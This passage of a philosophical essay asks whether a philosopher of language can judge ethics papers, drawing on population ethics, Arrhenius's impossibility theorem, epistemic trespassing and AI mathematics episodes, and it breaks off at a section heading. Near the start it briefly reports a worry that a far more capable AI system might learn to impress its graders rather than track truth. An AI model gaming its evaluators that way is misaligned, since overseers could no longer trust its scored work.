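Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, makes more modest use of the generation-evaluation gap in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). As one step among several, he wants developers to draw on the best human ability to evaluate philosophical reasoning, including reasoning that no human could have produced. To go beyond what humans can judge unaided, he would have AI systems help with the evaluation, and he would use tools that show how a system reached its answer.

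He also explains why ethics may be unusually hard to evaluate. People in 2025 couldn't check a forecast about 2027, but they could score the forecaster's older predictions or ask her to predict something a month away. In ethics, he writes, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". We can find out whether philosophers came to agree with an argument, but not whether they were right to. He adds that the right way to do ethics may partly depend on what humans are like, which would make it even less clear what the feedback should be.

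This makes it hard to test the recognition claim. To find out whether people can recognise good mathematics, we could give them correct and incorrect proofs and count how many they sort correctly. We can run the same kind of test in ethics with circular arguments, but not with competing theories about the value of populations, because we don't know which theory is correct.

The lack of feedback is a problem for specialists too. Doctors and chess players improve partly by finding out when they were wrong. A specialist who has judged two hundred papers about average utilitarianism has never found out which of them had true conclusions, so we should not assume that experience has made her better at recognizing true conclusions. She has had feedback on other matters, and a colleague may, for example, have shown her that an objection she thought was new had already been published. The lack of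 feedback therefore weakens her claim to be a better judge of the premises, but not her claim to know the debate.

A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, evidently Dai, also worries that human evaluations are unsafe when a much more capable system is trying to score well on them. Such a system might learn what impresses its graders instead of what is true. Human authors also write to please referees, but they are rarely so much cleverer than the referees that nobody could catch them.

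### Parfit without his name

Most philosophers first read Parfit because a teacher who already admired him put him on a reading list. If they were impressed, it may have been because they recognised how good he was or because they expected to be. A fair test would be to give philosophers an unsigned chapter by Parfit along with unsigned chapters by less distinguished authors, none of which they had read before.

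Parfit's early career comes close to such a test. He was 28 and had published almost nothing in philosophy when his article "Personal Identity" appeared in 1971. It quickly established his reputation. Its first readers could not have relied on the fame of *Reasons and Persons*, which he had not yet written, so at least some people recognised his quality from the work.

But many of those readers already knew the debate about personal identity, and could tell how his argument differed from earlier ones. The case is therefore better evidence that specialists can recognise good work by an unknown author than that generalists can. The article also appeared in *The Philosophical Review*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, so readers had some reason to expect it to be good. And we only hear about the successes, because an equally good article that nobody recognised in 1971 would not be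 used as an example.

The generalist has an advantage over, say, the reader of a medical trial, who has to trust that the patients existed. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* points out that a reader of philosophy can appreciate the force of an argument without taking the author's word for it. That takes more effort than accepting testimony, and many publications hardly ever get such a reading, but a judge of progress has agreed to make the effort. The philosopher of language can feel the force of the torment case for herself, though she can't tell this way how much of it would remain after she had heard the replies.

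### If philosophy is like other sciences

Another argument for the separation view starts from Williamson's claim that philosophy is much less special than philosophers think. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes his view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural science, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. On this view, its methods are not fundamentally different from theirs, and it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, not through a few visionary leaps. The post concludes that if developers can build AI systems that automate the other sciences, they can build systems that automate philosophy.

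A similar argument applies to human judges. If chemists and philosophers assess theories in much the same way, philosophers of language and ethicists must assess them even more similarly, so someone good at assessing theories of conditionals should be good at assessing theories of right and wrong.

In the shared method that Williamson (2019) describes in *Armchair Philosophy*, researchers prefer a theory with a few simple, informative and elegant general principles that together explain many apparently unrelated facts. Philosophers often have enough data for this without leaving their chairs. They ask what would be true in an imagined case, and Williamson thinks they answer with the same ability that we use in daily life to work out what would happen if we took a different job. He thinks this ability is fallible, since a judgement that everyone shares may reflect a common bias. But if he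 is right, ethicists and philosophers of language judge cases with the same faculty.

Williamson does not expect this method to yield many laws without exceptions in ethics, because human life is too messy. Biologists have the same problem, and they often make progress by building better models instead. For example, a biologist can study why species have two sexes and not three by working out what would happen to a species with three. Williamson thinks moral and political philosophers can use game theory in the same way. Suppose two farmers share a field. Each can add a cow, which earns its owner 3 but costs each farmer 2 in lost grass. Each farmer gains 1 by adding a cow, whatever the other does. But if both add one, each earns 3 and loses 4, so both are worse off than if neither had.

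The philosopher of language can check that model without help. But to know whether it is progress, she has to know whether it is better than the models ethicists already have. Williamson himself relies on this kind of comparison when he argues that today's models of knowledge and meaning are far better than those of 1950.

The comparison with the sciences may even favor the dependence view. A particle physicist and a kidney specialist both look for the best explanation of their data, and both use statistics, but medical journals don't ask physicists to decide whether a paper on kidney disease is an advance. If philosophy is like the sciences, we should expect ethics journals to need ethicists to judge their papers.

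Dai, whom the LessWrong post quotes, doubts that the methods are so similar. He says that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods look different, at least superficially. He therefore finds it suspicious that the same AI techniques would work equally well for both. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, but isn't confident. A commenter adds that we have imperfect formal theories of mathematical proof and of learning from evidence, but nothing remotely like them for philosophy.

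If Dai is right, nobody can say exactly what the philosopher of language's skill is, so she has less reason to trust that it will carry over to ethics. More generally, it is riskier to assume that someone who judges well in one part of philosophy will judge well in another. Dai's doubts don't show that the ethics specialist is the better judge, because the specialist can't say what the skill is either.

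### What a proof checker leaves to the judge

Mathematicians can now use a computer for part of the judging. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness in such specialised areas is "hard to establish without expert review". That August OpenAI announced ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of its model Astra had found the arguments, using about $2,000 of computation at the company's prices for another model. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the same model to write up the arguments as manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a program that checks proofs.

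Several of the August results concern famous problems, such as how densely spheres can fill a space with many dimensions. Someone who knows nothing about sphere packing can run Lean to check whether the formal proof is correct, so the separation view is plainly true for that one task.

Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* points out that experts must still check the translation into code and judge whether the results are new and relevant. If the translation is wrong, a correct proof can prove the wrong statement. For example, if a programmer's definition of "prime number" accidentally leaves out 2, Lean will accept a proof that all prime numbers are odd. Most of us would catch that mistake, but few people would catch a similar one in a definition about spheres in 24 dimensions. Experts are also needed to judge whether a result is new, because a limit on how densely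 spheres can pack is an advance only if it improves on the best limit already known.

Lean would help ethicists less. A circular argument is valid, so Lean would accept it. Lean would also accept the argument about parents if someone used the same symbol for every occurrence of "natural". That would remove the equivocation, but a reader would still have to find a single meaning for the symbol that makes every premise true without assuming the conclusion. Of the five faults, a proof checker is good at finding invalid steps, and it can expose some inconsistencies if someone states the author's claims precisely enough.

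The premises are also more of a problem in ethics than in mathematics. Williamson, following Bertrand Russell, thinks that even the first principles of mathematics are not all self-evident, and that mathematicians accept them partly because they lead to results that are clearly true. Ethicists can also defend a principle by showing that it gives the right answers about particular cases, but they disagree much more about which answers are right. A utilitarian who accepts that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient won't count this result against her theory.

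### Is there a general skill of judging arguments?

The separation view assumes that people can learn to judge arguments in general. Philosophers have disagreed about this since at least 1958, when Stephen Toulmin published *The Uses of Argument*. Toulmin thought arguments in different fields share a common layout but must meet different standards. In his best-known example, someone argues that Harry is presumably a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. The argument relies on the rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. This rule is based on British law and has exceptions, for instance if Harry has become an American.

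An ethical argument can have the same layout. Ann ought to help you move house because she promised to. The rule is that people ought to keep their promises unless there is an exception, such as your having threatened her. A generalist knows to ask what supports the rule and what the exceptions are, but nobody can look up the answers in a statute. A utilitarian might support the rule by saying that keeping promises usually makes people better off, while a Kantian might say that breaking a promise wrongs the person who relied on it. If Toulmin is right, the philosopher of language knows which questions to ask, but needs to know some ethics to tell whether the answers are good enough.

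John McPeck went further in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981), arguing that thinking is always about something, so there is no general skill of critical thinking to teach. What makes a reason good depends on the subject, and people who judge well in a subject do so mainly because they know a lot about it. The first step of this argument is weak. Writing is always about something too, but people who learn to write clear sentences about history can usually write clear sentences about chemistry. McPeck's claim about what makes people good judges is more plausible, but it needs evidence.

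Robert Ennis, who spent much of his career defending general critical thinking, replied in *Critical Thinking and Subject Specificity* (1989). He agreed that people need background knowledge to think well about a topic, and that fields differ somewhat in what they count as a good reason. But he pointed out that fields also have a lot in common. For example, in many fields a conflict of interest is a reason to trust a source less. He also complained that it is unclear what counts as a single subject.

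That complaint matters here because ethics and the philosophy of language might count as two subjects or as parts of one. Papers in both test general claims against imagined cases, and a paper on average utilitarianism needs little more than that and arithmetic. The philosopher of language is probably better prepared to judge that paper than one on medical consent, which might depend on how hospitals work and what the law requires. How much training in one area improves judgement in another is partly a question for psychologists, who have run experiments on it.

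Despite their dispute, Ennis and McPeck both think a judge needs to know something about the topic. She can learn some of it from a good paper. If the author sets out three objections and answers them, the judge can assess whether the answers work, but she can't tell from the paper whether the author has left out a fourth objection.

So the case for the separation view largely succeeds on whether the conclusion follows. It partly succeeds on whether the premises are credible, because the philosopher of language can notice when a premise is plausible only on one reading or conflicts with another premise, and she can consult her own judgement about cases. To judge whether someone has already answered the argument, she has only the replies that the author mentions. She can't tell from the paper whether the argument is new or whether it matters, though the author will usually claim both. She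 is therefore better at rejecting papers than at accepting them. She could quickly reject the argument about parents and explain what is wrong with it, but she still doesn't know whether the paper on average utilitarianism is an advance, even though she has found nothing wrong with it.

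## Why might recognising a good argument require knowing the earlier ones?

When the philosopher of language finds no fault in a paper, defenders of the dependence view think this tells her little about how good the argument is. They can argue as follows:

1. Most arguments in ethics are not proofs.
2. How far an argument of this kind supports its conclusion depends on its defeaters.
3. Most of the important defeaters are in earlier work, and authors do not mention all of them.
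4. So a judge who does not know the earlier work will miss many defeaters, and will think arguments are stronger than they are.

New information can't make a valid proof invalid. If every promise is binding and Ann made a promise, then her promise is binding, and that conclusion follows whatever else we learn about Ann. Ethicists more often argue that a theory is probably true because it is simple and gives the right answers in several cases. If someone then finds a case where it gives a terrible answer, we may have strong reason to doubt the theory, even though it is still simple and right about the other cases. An ethicist can also write a valid argument, but then she has to support its premises, usually with an argument about cases.

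Some defeaters are reasons to think the conclusion is false, while others only show that the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose an author argues that eating meat is fine because almost everyone who thinks about it finds it acceptable. One critic might reply that the animals suffer terribly. Another might point out that almost everyone has eaten meat since childhood, and would probably find it acceptable whether or not it was. The second critic takes away the author's reason for thinking that eating meat is fine, without arguing that it is wrong.

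If a debate is old, earlier work is a good place to look for defeaters. A theory that occurs to a clever newcomer today probably occurred to somebody forty years ago, and others have had forty years to attack it. In a new debate there is little to read, so specialists have less of an advantage.

A generalist who knows that she is missing defeaters can also allow for them. Suppose she has found that specialists have a serious objection to about eight in every ten papers that convince her. She can then give each new paper that convinces her a 20% chance of being free of serious objections, and on average she won't overrate them. But if an editor sends her ten papers and they all convince her, she still can't tell which ones to accept.

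### Judging outside one's field

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, gives a more general reason to distrust her verdict. Epistemic trespassers are experts in one field who pass judgement in a field where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work as he claimed, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud. Philosophers trespass too. When Colin McGinn published a book about disgust, reviewers complained that he had ignored the existing research.

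On Ballantyne's definition, an expert has enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to evaluate that evidence. If the objections and replies in a debate are part of its evidence, the philosopher of language lacks evidence about average utilitarianism, however skilled she is. Ethics and the philosophy of language belong to the same discipline, but this doesn't help her, because a field in Ballantyne's sense can be a very narrow set of questions.

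A trespasser might defend herself by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that her own evidence settles the question, or that her skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of these defences. The separation view relies mainly on the claim about skills. Against it, he cites a 1991 study in which Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high school students to explain events at the Battle of Lexington from incomplete and conflicting documents. The historians as a group did better than the students, and those who specialised in American history did better than the other historians. General training in weighing documents seems to have helped, but it did not fully replace knowledge of the period. Ballantyne thinks this is because people need background knowledge to apply a skill. For example, it is hard to consider both sides of a question without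 knowing what the other side has said.

The philosopher of language is in a better position than Pauling, though. Chemistry and cancer treatment are much further apart than two areas of philosophy, and Ballantyne accepts that skills are more likely to transfer between fields with the same underlying structure. He also thinks people can reasonably investigate questions outside their field, as long as they don't hold confident opinions about them. This helps a referee less, because the editor wants a verdict. But Ballantyne suggests that some verdicts may not involve trespassing. Socrates didn't need to be an expert on politics to show that an Athenian politician had contradicted himself, and the philosopher of language can do the same to an ethicist without being an expert on ethics.

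Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, treats trespassing as itself a defeater. On his view, the philosopher of language has a reason to trust her verdict less because she is judging outside her field, even if nobody has yet objected to the argument. He also warns that fluent replies to objections are evidence of familiarity and rhetorical skill, which outsiders easily mistake for expertise. So she should be careful about being impressed when an author raises three objections and answers them neatly.

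Levy does allow that deciding between competing answers may take less expertise than working one out, because the judge can build on what the competing experts agree about. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*, where they think trespassers with relevant skills and evidence can defend their judgements more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a trespasser must know how and to whom to defer, and must take the shape of the debate very seriously. The philosopher of language can't do that if she has read only the paper.

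### A theory that a generalist might approve

Population ethics is about how to compare outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. It contains an unusually clear example of a defeater that a generalist could miss.

Someone who gives up average utilitarianism because of the torment case might turn to total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better if it contains more total welfare. Adding ten people in torment lowers the total, so total utilitarianism correctly implies that adding them makes the outcome worse. But in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit pointed out that it also implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population that would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

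A life at welfare level 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total welfare of 1,000 billion, and two thousand billion people at level 1 have twice as much. Total utilitarianism therefore implies that the second outcome is better, even though those lives might consist of assembly-line work, potatoes and piped music, with just enough pleasure to make them worth living.

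Now suppose the philosopher of language receives a paper whose author avoids the Repugnant Conclusion with a different theory, critical-level utilitarianism. She doesn't know that the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed it in 1984. On this theory, a life makes an outcome better only if its welfare is above some positive level, say 10. To find the value of a population, we subtract 10 from each person's welfare and add up the results. Ten billion people at 100 then have a value of 900 billion. Each person at 1 contributes −9 to the total, so a population of such people has a negative value, and a larger one is even worse.

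The theory also passes the test that average utilitarianism failed. A person in torment at −90 has a value of −100, so adding ten such people makes the outcome worse. The author has stated the theory precisely and the arithmetic is correct. The philosopher of language has no objection and recommends that the journal accept the paper.

Then a colleague asks her to start with 1,000 people at 100 and compare adding 10 people at −100 with adding 1,000 people at +5. Neither addition affects the people who already exist.

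| | Add nobody | Add 10 people at −100 | Add 1,000 people at +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 100 | 98.0 | 52.5 |
| Change in value with a critical level of 10 | 0 | −1,100 | −5,000 |
| Change in total welfare | 0 | −1,000 | +5,000 |

Both average and critical-level utilitarianism imply that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, such as ten people in torment rather than a thousand people whose lives are worth living. Gustaf Arrhenius (2000) calls this the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. Average utilitarianism implies it because a few terrible lives can lower the average less than many mediocre ones. Critical-level utilitarianism implies it because every life between 0 and 10 counts as a small loss, and enough small losses outweigh a few large ones. Lowering the critical level to 0 would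 avoid the problem, but it would turn the theory into total utilitarianism and bring back the Repugnant Conclusion.

A specialist would probably have thought of this objection before finishing the paper. Arrhenius's article appeared in *Economics and Philosophy*. A later paper in the same journal, *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, describes the tension between avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion and avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion as well known.

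But the objection is less clearly fatal. As the table shows, both theories imply that adding nobody is best, so neither gives us a reason to create people in torment if we can avoid creating anyone. The Uehiro Centre blog post *Embracing the “sadistic” conclusion* calls the conclusion practically empty and accepting it trivial. Arrhenius himself notes that the philosopher Erik Carlson doubts whether the conclusion is unacceptable.

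Critical-level utilitarianism also has an implication that is harder to accept. With a critical level of 10, a million people with welfare of −100 have a total value of −110 million, and 23 million people with welfare of 5 have a total value of −115 million. So, on this theory, a world where everyone's life is worth living can be worse than one where everyone is in torment. Arrhenius calls this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. Average utilitarianism does not imply it, since an average of 5 is better than an average of −100. Someone who knows only that both theories lead to the Sadistic Conclusion might wrongly think they are equally bad in this respect.

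### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

The author might go back and look for a theory that avoids both conclusions. Arrhenius proved that no theory that ranks all possible populations by people's welfare alone can do this while also meeting four other conditions that most people would accept. In plain words, his six conditions are:

- Dominance. If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the population that is better off is better.
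- Addition. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number of people who are even worse off.
- Minimal Non-Extreme Priority. There is some number of people with wonderful lives such that adding them, together with one person whose life is slightly bad, is at least as good as adding the same total number of people with lives barely worth living.
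- No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. An unequal population is never better than a perfectly equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.
- No Repugnant Conclusion.
- No Sadistic Conclusion.

The proof shows that any theory meeting all six conditions would rank some populations in a circle. Suppose that on some theory, 1,000 people at 100 are at least as good as any number of people at 4 or below. Suppose also that adding 50 people at 100 and one at −1 is at least as good as adding 51 people at 4. A theory that meets the conditions might need much larger numbers than these, but the proof works in the same way. Now consider five populations:

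| Population | Who is in it | Why it is at least as good as the next one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 111,050 people at 2 | B is the same size but unequal, and its average is only about 1.94 |
| B | 1,050 people at 100 and 110,000 at 1 | Otherwise it would be better to add one person at −1 than 110,000 people at 1, which is the Sadistic Conclusion |
| C | 1,050 people at 100 and one at −1 | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |
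| D | 1,000 people at 100 and 51 at 4 | Explained below |
| E | 1,000 people at 100 and 110,050 at 3 | – |

The comparison of D with E starts with just the 1,000 people at 100. If the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, this population is at least as good as one of 111,050 people at 4. That larger population is at least as good as E, because E is the same size but unequal, and its average is only about 3.87. So the population of 1,000 is at least as good as E.

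Adding 51 people at 4 to the original 1,000 gives D. If this does not make things worse, D is at least as good as the original 1,000, and therefore at least as good as E. If it does make things worse, then by the Addition condition it is at least as bad to add 110,050 people at 3 instead, which gives E. Either way, D is at least as good as E.

So A is at least as good as E. But A and E are the same size, and everyone in E has a welfare of at least 3, while everyone in A has a welfare of 2. By Dominance, E is better than A, which contradicts the claim that A is at least as good as E.

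While checking the steps, the philosopher of language might notice that several go from "B is not better than A" to "A is at least as good as B", which assumes that we can always compare the two. Arrhenius agrees that the proof fails without this assumption. But he doubts that someone who cares only about welfare could explain why we couldn't compare, for example, a population with wonderful lives and one with lives barely worth living.

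Other philosophers' attempts to solve the problem are consistent with the theorem. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a theory that behaves like total utilitarianism for small populations and like average utilitarianism for large ones. Arrhenius applies one version of it to a single person with a welfare of 100. Adding one person at −1 gives a value of about 94, while adding two people at +1 gives about 92, so the theory implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Theodore Sider's theory avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions, but it sometimes ranks an unequal population above an equal one with more welfare. Sider himself rejected it because it favours inequality. Ranking populations by how well off their worst-off member is would violate Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, because one slightly bad life would outweigh any number of wonderful ones.

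Non-utilitarians can't simply ignore the problem either. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) argue in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that it arises for every moral theory on which welfare matters, at least when other things are equal.

### Could a checklist replace the reading?

Defenders of the separation view can also use the theorem to support their position. If it is correct, every new theory that ranks all populations by welfare must violate at least one of the six conditions, so the philosopher of language can use them as a checklist. She can work out which condition a proposed solution violates, and whether its author admits this, without reading Ng or Sider. She could also start with an encyclopedia entry, *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), which lists the main ways of avoiding the conclusion and notes that they have counterintuitive results of their own.

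A good philosopher of language might not even need the list. Critical-level utilitarianism counts a life at +5 as a loss, so a natural question is how many such losses would be as bad as a life of torment. Answering it takes two lines of arithmetic, so she could well find the Sadistic Conclusion in an afternoon.

This is a strong reply, and it shows that someone can judge at least some papers in ethics well after learning very little about the debate. But she would be much less likely to come up with the five populations in Arrhenius's proof. Without the proof, she might wrongly conclude from her counterexample that the author has made a bad mistake and that a better theory would avoid both conclusions. A specialist knows that every rival theory of this kind has a serious problem too, and might therefore think the paper worth publishing if its author explains why the Sadistic Conclusion is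 the least bad option. So a judge who doesn't know the literature can be too harsh as well as too generous, which the argument from defeaters leaves out.

Arrhenius could write the checklist because he knew which theories philosophers had proposed, how each had failed and which principles they were reluctant to give up. A judge who uses it relies on his knowledge of the debate, even if she has little of her own.

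### When the checklist goes out of date

In 2021, 29 researchers, including Zuber and Venkatesh, published a joint statement about one item on the list, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They say that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that the conclusion has had too much attention, and that other properties of a theory may turn out to be decisive. The signatories include Ng and Hilary Greaves, who is one of the judges of the AI Philosophy Competition.

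The signatories do not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion, and they disagree about why avoiding it should not be a requirement. Some think our intuitions about it are unreliable. We can't really imagine trillions of people, and when we try to imagine a life barely worth living, we may picture one that is actually bad. Others read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, since accepting it might be better than giving up one of the other conditions. The signatories also report that Parfit, late in his career, called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because we can't reject strong arguments just by saying their conclusions are implausible.

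Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, go further and argue that no plausible theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, including theories that people usually think avoid it, such as average utilitarianism. Suppose 1,000 people are already in torment at −100, and nothing we do will affect them. We can add either 100 people at 100 or 5,000 people at 1. Adding the 100 people with wonderful lives would raise the average to about −82, while adding the 5,000 people with lives barely worth living would raise it to about −16. So average utilitarianism implies that we should add the 5,000, although they would have only half as much total welfare as the 100. Total utilitarianism, which people usually criticise for implying the Repugnant Conclusion, implies here that we should add the 100.

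A defender of average utilitarianism could reply that Parfit compared whole populations, not additions to an existing one. But if the comparison between the 100 and the 5,000 seems just as repugnant, average utilitarianism still has the feature that bothered people in Parfit's example. A judge who had memorised the checklist in 2000 would have credited average utilitarianism with passing a test that, according to Budolfson and Spears, it fails.

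Arrhenius's proof still shows that the six conditions conflict. But the number of specialists who think a theory must meet all six has changed, and the philosopher of language can't learn that by checking the proof again.

In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proved another impossibility theorem, which replaces the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker and more convincing one. So a theory that accepts the Repugnant Conclusion still has to violate one of the newer theorem's conditions. Someone who knew the theorem from 2000 and the statement from 2021, but not this result, might wrongly think that philosophers could escape the conflict just by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

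She would also have to decide how much weight to give the statement. Several readers criticised it in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for ...* (2021), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. One complained that it contained little argument and appealed to its authors' authority. Another asked how we know there aren't thirty equally prominent people who think the Repugnant Conclusion is very important. Others replied that the arguments had been in print for years, and that no journal would have published them as new. If so, a specialist who had read those arguments in the 2000s could have updated her checklist long before 2021. The philosopher of language would have had to wait for the statement, and she still wouldn't know whether its signatories were typical of the field.

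Defenders of the separation view could say that she just needs a newer list. But to know when the old list had gone out of date, she or someone she trusts would have to follow the debate.

Population ethics is also the part of ethics where a checklist is most likely to work, because so many of its claims are about numbers. Suppose instead that a paper is about whether poor people can freely consent to sell a kidney. A critic might object that the author's account of consent would also rule out dangerous jobs, and the author might reply that miners can quit but donors can't get their kidneys back. A judge has no theorem here to show her which combinations of views are possible, and a list of objections would not help her much unless she also knew the replies and which of them people had found unconvincing.

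On the other hand, we can't infer from a single example how often a generalist would misjudge a paper. Critical-level utilitarianism has a famous objection that fits into a small table, and many papers have nothing like it. Even in this case, the specialist's advantage depends on the date. When Blackorby and Donaldson proposed the theory in 1984, nobody could have looked up Arrhenius's article, which appeared sixteen years later. A specialist who refereed their paper might have had to find the problem herself, just as the philosopher of language would. If she had read *Reasons and Persons*, which came out that year, she would have known Parfit's objections to average utilitarianism, but critical-level utilitarianism gives the right answer about adding people in torment, so she might well have recommended publication too.

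## How can a judge tell whether an argument is new or already answered?

Unlike a referee in 1984, a referee today can look up the Sadistic Conclusion, provided she knows what to look for.

Whether an argument is new depends on what other people wrote earlier, so a judge can't tell by reading the paper more carefully. The same paper on ten people in torment would have been new in 1980 but is not new now. One earlier text is enough to show that an argument is old, but she could show that it is new only by ruling out every earlier text, including those in languages she can't read. In practice she searches for a while and, if she finds nothing, infers that the argument is probably new. How reliable this is depends on how thoroughly she searched.

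### Experts who missed a precursor

*A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance* (Tai, 1994), published in *Diabetes Care*, presented a method for summarising how a patient's blood sugar rises and falls after a sugary drink. The method divides the area under the curve into rectangles and triangles and adds them up. Suppose the reading is 5 at the start, 9 after half an hour and 7 after an hour. The first half hour gives a rectangle of 30 × 5 = 150 and a triangle of ½ × 30 × 4 = 60. The second gives a rectangle of 210 and a triangle of 30, so the total is 450.

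"Tai's model" is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in calculus courses and which Babylonian astronomers used before 50 BC. The referees and editors didn't notice, but several readers did and wrote to the journal to object to the name. Tai replied that she had worked the method out independently in 1981, and that her colleagues, who were already using it, wanted something to cite.

The referees may have known the literature on diabetes very well, but the information they needed was in a first-year mathematics textbook, and a generalist with the right background would have seen the problem at once. The same can happen in ethics. If an ethicist announces a puzzle about exactly when an embryo becomes a person, the philosopher of language may recognise it as a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap, which her own field studies. So an ethicist has an advantage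 as a judge only when the earlier version of the argument is in the literature she knows.

Experts' impressions of an idea's novelty can also change considerably even when the idea's history has not. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked researchers to rate project ideas about language models without telling them which came from people and which from an AI system. The researchers rated the AI system's ideas as more novel. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each spent about a hundred hours on the project and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers judged the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale, the average novelty score of the AI ideas fell from 5.78 to 4.73, while that of the human ideas stayed at 4.9. The remaining difference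 was not statistically significant.

The organisers had not allowed substantial changes to the proposed methods, so the ideas were about as original as before. At least one of the two scores for the AI ideas must have reflected something other than originality. Perhaps reviewers could see resemblances to earlier work more easily once someone had spelled the method out. Or perhaps disappointing results made the projects seem less original, since the score for excitement fell even further, from 5.65 to 3.90. The two rounds had different reviewers, which makes the cause harder to identify.

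### What exactly is the argument?

To check whether an argument is new, the judge first has to decide what the argument is. If she describes the torment paper too broadly, as "an objection to average utilitarianism", she will find dozens of precursors that have little to do with it, and if she describes it too narrowly, as the claim that adding ten people at −90 to ten people at −100 is no improvement, she will find none. It is more useful to describe it as the claim that, under average utilitarianism, adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can make an outcome better, as long as the people already there are even worse off.

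The philosopher of language can get this far on her own by varying the example. If she changes the number of extra people from ten to a thousand, the average still rises, so the number doesn't matter. If she moves them from −90 to −110, the average falls, so it matters that they are better off than the others.

She might still describe the argument too narrowly. If she doesn't know that ethicists treat the theory's dependence on the welfare of unaffected people as a separate problem, she will search only for papers about torment.

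### Searching under other names

In his version of the objection, Parfit calls the theory the Average Principle and the case Hell Three. Sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, and would make these people's children suffer slightly less. The Average Principle implies that these people ought to have children. Someone who searched for "average utilitarianism" and "torment" could easily miss Parfit's version, while a specialist would remember it without searching.

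Mathematicians have also had trouble telling which of Paul Erdős's problems have already been solved. He posed well over a thousand of them in scattered papers and letters, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, keeps a website that lists them as open or solved. In October 2025 researchers at OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to look for solutions. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, one of them first posted, accurately, that the model had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it twenty years earlier. A colleague then reported that it had identified ten problems "listed as open". Finally, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

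Bloom objected that "open" on his site means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (Slashdot, *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, 2025). The solutions had all been published already. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. The claim was wrong because people assumed that no solution existed if one expert didn't know of any.

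The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe the searches in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of reports on the model's use in research. Their examples show why people had overlooked these solutions:

- The paper that solves problem 515 is about a more general class of functions, and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. To see that it applies, a reader has to check that its definition of the class allows for points where the function is infinite.
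- The solution to problem 1043 is in a brief aside between two theorems, and relies on an earlier paper in German. Even the published review of the later paper overlooked it.
- Sawhney had spent time on problem 490 as a graduate student before he found that a paper had solved it in 1976. Its title was "On a problem of P. Erdős".

People kept making this mistake after that. On Christmas morning 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that an AI model had solved problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto, who had made the same mistake before, called it "gut-wrenching" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly (Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026)). In early January, the pair used OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728,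 and this time nobody could find an earlier solution.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, allows a rough estimate of how often this happens. Drawing on a register kept by the website's community, it counts about 60 cases in which an AI system worked largely alone and nobody has identified comparable earlier work, and about 25 in which somebody identified it afterwards. So about three in ten of these results turned out to have a precedent, and the share could rise as people keep looking.

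Finding precursors to an argument should be harder in ethics than for Erdős problems. An Erdős problem has a fairly exact statement that one can search for, and people disagree much less about whether a proof solves it than about whether an objection refutes a moral theory.

### Experts who went looking for copies

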